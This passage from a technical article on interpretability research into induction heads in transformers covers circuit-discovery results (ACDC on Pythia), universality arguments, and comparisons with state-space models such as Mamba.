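|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Current and previous token, through all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Four first-layer heads exactly as they are | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Three of those heads, as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
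| The same, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The textbook circuit does worst on the queries, partly because it leaves out the transformed copies of the current token that first-layer heads supply. The QK trace leaves them out too, so it captures only part of the match, even for a head that does match previous-token tags.

In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the three separate ones. For the textbook circuit, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This suggests that the textbook circuit's mistakes about queries, keys and values are mostly separate, and it explains how three partly correct claims can together give a poor explanation.

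The fourth hypothesis recovered the most, but it is also the least specific. It lets the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token run as normal, without specifying what they do. A hypothesis that kept the entire model would recover 100% but explain nothing. The hypotheses in the last two rows recovered slightly less but describe more precisely what these heads do.

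The exceptions in the last row show that even the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it attends from "ve" back to "I" and skips the apostrophe. It also behaves differently after "a" and "an". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical, and replaced the head's attention only with attention from a position of the same type.

An average loss can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose the model's losses on two tokens are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1. The average is the same, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although both predictions have changed a lot. This problem can be avoided by comparing losses token by token, as Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues did with path patching.

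These figures, like the path-patching ones, come from one small model on web text, so they may not hold for repeated random tokens or larger models.

### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers can also search for a circuit with an algorithm such as ACDC, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections between them. ACDC goes through the edges one by one, replacing the information each one carries with information from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

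Makou and colleagues used ACDC to ask whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target word next. In the corrupted prompts, random words replace the repeated five.

They sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts for each condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges found in both by the number found in at least one. The last column shows how much of the full circuit's accuracy remains with only the edges that ACDC chose in all five conditions.

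| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Kept by edges found in all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14% |

The circuits worked almost as well on other frequency bands as on their own, even though circuits from the same band shared slightly but reliably more edges than circuits from different bands. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

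Much of the variation comes from ACDC's search. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges for a given band appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked on the prompts from the other runs. If either of two edges is sufficient, small differences in the prompts may determine which one ACDC deletes.

In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the common bands got only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

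#### Evidence for a common mechanism

In the four larger models, the edges that ACDC chose in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lost. The strict core contains many of the previous-token and induction heads, including all 25 heads with the usual induction attention pattern in the 1.4B model. So the different circuits seem to be built around the same copying heads.

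Makou and colleagues also added a circuit's remaining edges to the strict core. These edges helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The researchers describe them as edges that ACDC chose for only one band, but in all five models the gain from adding them equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the test may have included every edge outside the core.

In another test, they took the residual stream at the end of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervention worked best in late layers, where the stream probably already contains the answer. Two circuits could find the target in different ways and still write it into the stream in the same form.

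In the standard prompts, the target is always 15 places back, so a circuit could in theory rely on that distance. Makou and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M on prompts without the ten extra words, which puts the target 5 places back. The circuits from the standard prompts still got 88.9% on these, compared with 92.4% on the standard ones, so they can't depend on a fixed distance.

#### The positive control

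To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a token and output the token that followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and output an answer it had memorised in training.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer, while memorised answers depended on the MLPs after that layer. Across all six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

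The method can therefore tell whether a model is copying or using memory, but that is a large difference, and telling apart two ways of matching a prefix would be much harder. In the main task, all five words before the target repeat, so a head that matches one token and a head that requires two matching tokens in a row would both find the target. If a model had a separate circuit for each, and ACDC found one with rare words and the other with common words, both circuits would work on every band. Good transfer shows that two circuits can do the same job on the tested inputs, but they may do it in different ways.

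Makou and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their results fit the idea that a model contains several independent pathways for the task, but don't establish it. They list other limits too:

- They studied one family of models and varied only how common the words were.
- ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so it can't detect differences between positions.
- They didn't look for differences between features inside a head or MLP.
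- Depending on the model, the transfer test could miss an own-band advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.
- The small transformers in the positive control may not resemble competing mechanisms in pretrained models.

The study also shows that testing whole components instead of individual connections can greatly change a circuit's measured accuracy. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it, even if the circuit includes only one of those connections. For the strict core of the 1.4B model, this more lenient test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Experiments that keep or remove whole heads have the same weakness, because they can't show which of a head's connections the model uses.

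### When several explanations pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts all the explanations that pass the usual tests in very small networks. One of these networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tried every possible circuit in it, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of those circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

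They also worked in the opposite direction, looking in the network for a given algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the neurons, including some for each. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but usually still left more than one.

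These are toy networks, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models may be different. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why. The Pythia results suggest that at least part of the problem remains, since ACDC found many different circuits for one task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

The two studies draw different conclusions from similar findings because they count mechanisms differently. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats two explanations as conflicting if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Makou and colleagues treat circuits with different edges as one mechanism if the circuits are interchangeable in function. Suppose two induction heads match tags in the same way but read them from different previous-token heads. Their explanations would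 conflict by the first standard, but the two heads could share a mechanism by the second.

Neither equal scores nor the discovery of different circuits proves whether two heads have the same mechanism. To find out, researchers would need an experiment that would give different results under the proposed mechanisms, such as swapping previous-token tags.

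## Whether the scores show one mechanism across models

Researchers have found heads that pass the prefix-matching test in many transformers with two or more layers. This could mean that all these models have learned the same mechanism. Interpretability researchers use the term universality for the idea that separately trained models develop the same features and circuits.

Olsson and colleagues quote an earlier comparison with anatomy to explain why universality matters. If every species had an unrelated anatomy, biologists would have little reason to study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones. Similarly, if every language model had its own mechanism for induction, researchers would have to work it out again for each new model.

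Olsson and colleagues claim that both the attention pattern and the circuit behind it are universal. The scores are evidence that the pattern is universal, but the evidence for the circuit's universality comes from the weights of small models.

### The continuity argument

Olsson and colleagues argue from continuity to extend the second claim to large models. They tracked six full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that these developed much as the small models did. In every model with more than one layer, heads that pass the tests form abruptly early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

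In-context learning improves in the same period. Before this period, the models' loss is less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Afterwards it is about 0.4 nats lower, which means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The models' predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens also change in similar ways over training.

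Olsson and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same between small and large models, since none of their measurements show a change. They rate this argument only as an analogy, and they warn that large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones. They say their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models is correlational overall.

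They hypothesize that large models have circuits with the "same or similar mechanism", which may match several tokens or abstract features instead of one identical token. The hypothesis therefore defines the mechanism fairly broadly and allows for some differences between models.

### Other heads that form at the same time

Olsson and colleagues themselves offer an alternative explanation. Early in training, a model may learn to combine the outputs of heads in different layers, which would let many kinds of composition head form at once, including induction heads. Larger models have more heads, so they have more room for the other kinds, and above some size those could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

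Both explanations predict that heads that pass the tests will appear at about the same time as a jump in in-context learning. Ablation could distinguish the two explanations, but Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so testing a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute.

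The timing is also less precise for these models. The researchers saved snapshots at doubling intervals (about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens in the four smaller full-scale models). Only one of these snapshots falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so two changes could happen at different times in that period and still seem simultaneous.

The alternative mainly challenges the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models. It doesn't show that induction heads work differently, because they could all match previous-token tags, as in the toy model, while other heads produce most of the in-context learning.

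### What the large-model measurements leave out

The continuity argument has a more serious gap on whether the heads work in the same way across models. Olsson and colleagues report the QK trace, which measures matching through previous-token heads, only for small models. For the full-scale models, they report losses, in-context learning and prefix-matching scores. These could all stay the same even if some heads in a large model found their targets through a different mechanism, so a lack of visible change is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

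The in-context learning score is especially weak evidence of a shared mechanism because it is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens, then improve by roughly the same amount as small models over the rest of the text. Olsson and colleagues think this later improvement is probably harder for a large model, since it starts from a lower loss. Two models could therefore get the same score by learning different things from the context.

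Some differences do appear with scale. Only the models above 16 layers have the "anti-copying" heads, which match prefixes but get negative copying scores.

The models in this group handle position in a way that prevents them from using pointer arithmetic, the main alternative to previous-token tags. This makes a shared mechanism more plausible among them, but it also means the results provide little evidence about models such as GPT-2, which can use pointer arithmetic.

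### Replications in other models

In a comment published with the 2022 article, Tom Lieberum reports potential induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models. He used only the behavioural criterion and found the heads mostly from the middle layers onward. His examples include head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. He gave the models the opening of *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated at the end. Virtually every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time.

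This is good evidence that the signature appears outside Anthropic's models. But a head that follows pointers would produce the same pattern, and Olsson and colleagues reported seeing pointer arithmetic in GPT-2.

Adam Scherlis, whose comment appears alongside Lieberum's, checked the mechanism, but only in two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced a previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the head. They also replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule: attend to exact one-token matches and the first token of the text. This recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

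The two replications support different claims. Scherlis found a similar mechanism in models much like the original toy model. Lieberum found a similar signature in larger models but did not test their mechanism.

### Induction in one layer with smeared keys

A small change to the architecture lets a transformer do induction without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues call the result a smeared-key model, and this is the change that gave their one-layer model the jump in in-context learning. The key at position $j$ becomes

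$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The head learns the number $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, during training.

Suppose the text contains "fig oak tin" and later "oak" again, and the head has learned $s = 0.2$. Each key is then 20% the current token and 80% the previous one, so the key at "tin" is 80% "oak" and the key at the first "oak" is 20% "oak". If the query for "oak" scores 10 against a pure "oak" key and 0 against any other, it scores 8 at "tin" and 2 at the first "oak". After the softmax, "tin" has about 400 times the weight of the first "oak". With $s = 0.5$, both positions would score 5 and get equal weight.

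A two-layer model with smeared keys showed the jump earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues take this as evidence that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for such a large improvement, but they caution against strong conclusions about large models.

The smeared head uses the same algorithm as the toy model because it still matches the current token against the one before the target. Its circuit is different because the architecture, rather than another head, supplies the earlier token. The QK trace isn't defined for a one-layer model. An induction head can therefore work without the two-head circuit, but only in a transformer designed to allow this.

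### Recall without attention heads

State-space models are harder to compare with transformers because they have no attention heads in the usual sense. They process a text in order and summarise it in a fixed-size internal state, whereas a transformer's heads can look back at every earlier position. The standard prefix-matching score therefore doesn't apply to them, and researchers have to compare the two kinds of model by their behaviour or by interventions.

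Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of several kinds on associative recall. Each input is a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys, such as

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

where the right answer is 3. There were 32 pairs in each list, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values.

To find out how a model linked "C" to "3", they used an interchange intervention. They replaced the first "C" with another token, which removed the information needed to answer. Then they restored the second layer's input at one position to its value from the original list and checked whether the model could answer again. If restoring the input at "3" was enough, the first layer must have stored "C" there, as it would with a previous-token tag. If restoring the input at the final "C" was enough, the first layer had already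 brought the necessary information to that position.

The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest version of each of four models. The model Based combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and Mamba is a widely used state-space model.

| Model | Original list | First "C" replaced | Restored at "3" | Restored at final "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
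| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Mamba does nearly as well as the transformer but gets the answer differently. The transformer result is also evidence that transformers converge on tags, because restoring the position of "3" worked at all four model widths that learned the task. Pointer arithmetic would have required restoring the final "C" instead, because the first layer would have copied the pointer there.

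#### Whether Mamba does induction

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba doesn't solve the task by induction, then later in the same paper conclude that it does, because they define induction differently each time.

Each Mamba layer has a short convolution, which mixes information from a position and the few positions before it. When the researchers shortened the convolution so it no longer reached the previous token, Mamba failed to learn the task. They then restored the convolution's output at different positions and found that only one of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to a useful degree had moved the key to its value. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution had moved it to the next key ("F" in the example).

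Mamba's convolution links the key with its value, and a later step retrieves the pair. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because it still has two stages. Mamba and the transformer share a mechanism if it is defined by those two stages, but not if the definition includes where the link is stored.

Mamba also used a different mechanism when the task changed. Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John". With its convolutions removed, Mamba still gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%. It now stored the key at the value and retrieved it in the second layer, much as a transformer does. So the same architecture can use either mechanism, depending on its components and the data.

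These were small models trained on one artificial task at a time. Arora and colleagues suggest that their result may explain the induction-like mechanisms that other researchers have seen in Mamba models trained on natural language, but they didn't test this.

#### Larger state-space models

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models in *Beyond Semantics*, a separate study from their work on temporal dependencies. Each prompt repeated an "anchor" token between runs of random tokens and ended with the anchor. On average over 5,000 prompts, all seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the anchor earlier.

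In the transformers, ablating the heads with the highest induction scores usually reduced this probability more than ablating random heads. The other models have no such scores, so the researchers ranked channels (the individual dimensions of a layer's output) by how strongly each seemed to affect the log-probability of the right token. Removing the top 5% of channels cut the average probability of the tokens after the anchor by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% when they removed random channels.

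The large drops aren't surprising, because Bajaj and colleagues chose the channels for their effect on this prediction. The drops show that some channels matter much more than others, but not what those channels compute. The researchers say the channels have a similar function to induction heads, but they don't claim a one-to-one equivalence.

In a second experiment, the prompt contained five groups of three tokens. Each group had the same anchor in the middle, but its own first and last tokens. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one group, so the model had to use both to predict the third. The transformers usually gave the right token the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for groups near the end of the prompt. RecurrentGemma did about as well as the transformers, perhaps because it combines recurrent layers with local attention. Models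 that all favour the token after a repeated anchor can therefore differ when they have to match two tokens.

### A speech model with a text model's heads

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* found heads with high prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM, which processes speech and text tokens. The researchers gave the model example sentences in writing, each with a recording, then asked it to speak a new sentence. Ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores on speech tokens greatly reduced the model's ability to learn from the examples, while ablating random heads had a small effect.

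Half of those 50 heads were also among the top 50 for text. Ablating only the 25 specific to speech did about as much damage as ablating all 50. High-scoring heads therefore appeared again in a new kind of data, and they again played a causal role in in-context learning. The study used prefix matching as a proxy for induction heads and did not test copying or check the mechanism.

SpiritLM is also not an independent case, because it is Llama-2-7B trained further on speech and text. Its induction heads may come from the original text model. Llama-2-7B generally has higher prefix-matching scores than SpiritLM, so the additional training may even have weakened some of those heads. Finding induction heads in a speech model trained from scratch would be better evidence that speech leads models to develop them.

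### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in its V2 model. The method saves memory by compressing the information from which a layer's heads build their keys and values. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model with latent attention that has 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads each. They identified five induction heads, all in layer 12, and strong previous-token heads in earlier layers.

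The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25. S and colleagues tested them on 50 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, instead of the standard repeated random tokens. Stories contain many predictable words, so this test doesn't rule out heads that attend to likely continuations without matching a prefix. The low scores also don't show that the heads are weak, because a story may contain several earlier matches or none worth copying. The researchers didn't test copying or ablate the heads.

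They suggest that the shared compression forces induction heads into one layer, since ordinary transformers can have them in several layers. But they had no ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison. Induction heads can also share a layer without compression, as in an ordinary two-layer model, where they can form only in the second layer.

S and colleagues also tested what information survives the compression. At layer 12, a simple classifier could identify the token at a position 73% of the time from the compressed vector, compared with 97% from the full residual stream. It could place the token in the right one of 16 position ranges only 22% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Token information survives better than position information, but they didn't check whether information about the previous token survives, which the keys would need for the two-head circuit. They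 call their work an initial data point, and for induction heads it shows only that something resembling the attention pattern can occur with latent attention.

### Equally accurate models with different circuit sizes

Models can differ internally even when they have the same architecture and do equally well on a task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, which shared a training recipe and differed from each other only in random seed. The task was indirect-object identification, as in the sentence about Mary and John. All six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate.

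For each model, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. They replaced each subset's activations with those from another prompt and measured how often the model's answer changed to match that prompt. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest subset that changed the answer this way more than 90% of the time. Circuit size was three in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

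With a threshold of 95%, even models that differed only in seed had circuits of either two or three heads. In one of them, the circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. He and colleagues found similar variation in 30 recurrent networks that all reached perfect accuracy on another task. Ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

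A threshold can make a small difference in performance look like a change of circuit. If the best pair of heads succeeded 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another, the models' circuit sizes at the 95% threshold would differ even though the pairs performed almost equally well. Circuit size also doesn't determine the mechanism, because two models could use pairs of heads in different ways or divide the same mechanism among different numbers of heads.

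The result shows that accuracy can't establish that two models have the same circuit, even if they share an architecture and a training recipe. It doesn't show whether the induction heads in these models differ, because indirect-object identification involves more than induction. By comparison, the interchangeable Pythia circuits contained different connections but did nearly the same job.

### Why testing more models may not help

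It might seem that a large enough survey of models would eventually settle the question. He and colleagues provide a way to calculate whether an experiment can establish a claim about mechanism, however often researchers repeat it. Let $\theta$ be the real network and $\theta'$ any network for which the claim is false. The experiment's information per trial is

$$D^* = \max_w \; \inf_{\theta'} \; \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

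where $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on test $a$, $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of results that network $\theta$ gives on that test, and KL measures how different two distributions are. In other words, $D^*$ is how well the best mix of tests separates the real network from the most similar network that would make the claim false.

A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim and has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. For an error rate of 5% and a $D^*$ of 0.5, this is about six trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

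The prefix-matching test can't show that a head uses previous-token tags. An ideal head that matches tags and an ideal head that follows pointers attend to the same positions on repeated random tokens, so $D^*$ is zero for this claim. Averaging over 10,000 sequences instead of 10 would make the score more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the two heads. The copying test doesn't help either, because both heads can copy equally well.

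Testing more models has the same limitation. If both the tag and pointer mechanisms can produce heads that pass, finding such heads in fifty models instead of five does not make tags more likely than pointers. Researchers who select heads for prefix matching and copying will find both behaviors in every head they select, whichever mechanism produces them.

Passing heads in many transformers still show that attending directly to the token after the match is common. The test can fail, as it does in ordinary one-layer models, which have no such heads. Larger transformers could also have retrieved information about that token from a later position, which would score zero. Most of the Mamba models in the associative recall experiment did something similar. A survey of passing heads would miss induction that happens in other ways, so it can't show how much of it there is.

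### Shared architecture and shared data

The comparisons between models support different degrees of similarity:

| Models compared | Behaviour | Scores | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's small and large transformers | recurred | recurred | checked only in small models |
| GPT-2 and GPT-Neo | recurred | met the behavioural criterion | not checked |
| Transformers with smeared keys | jump in in-context learning recurred | not the focus of the experiment | same algorithm, different circuit |
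| Mamba on associative recall | mostly recurred | not applicable | usually stores the link elsewhere |
| Larger state-space models | mostly recurred | not applicable | not identified |
| SpiritLM | in-context learning recurred | prefix matching recurred | not checked, possibly inherited |
| Latent-attention model | not tested separately | low scores on stories | not checked |
| GPT-2 models with different seeds | equal accuracy on another task | not measured | circuit size differed |

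Evidence from ordinary transformers makes it unlikely that the mechanism varies freely between models, or even between heads in one model, as a radical form of multiple realization would claim. In the associative recall experiment, transformers of every width that learned the task stored the key at the value. In Pythia, heads that attend to the token that induction predicts also tend to be strongly connected to previous-token heads. These results concern the mechanism itself, so they are better evidence for convergence than any number of passing scores.

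Shared architecture could explain much of the convergence across models. Transformers can easily attend to the previous token, and many later heads can use the result. The circuit is different in smeared-key and Mamba models, which have different architectures. So a mechanism that recurs in ordinary transformers may not recur in models whose architecture makes another solution easier.

Shared training data could also matter. Olsson and colleagues trained the models in each series on the same examples in the same order, except for a set of small models trained on books. These small models developed in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular dataset. But books and web pages both contain many repeated phrases, which induction helps predict. Lieberum found that a model could easily learn induction from artificial data with a context of only four tokens. He suggests that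 whether induction heads form depends mainly on how much induction helps predict the data.

These explanations are compatible with a shared mechanism, since they give reasons why models might converge on one. They also help predict where models would stop sharing it. A good test would be to train transformers separately, on different data and with different ways of representing position, including some that allow pointer arithmetic, and then swap the previous-token tags in each model. If attention moved with the tags in all of them, the evidence for convergence would be much stronger than the scores alone provide.
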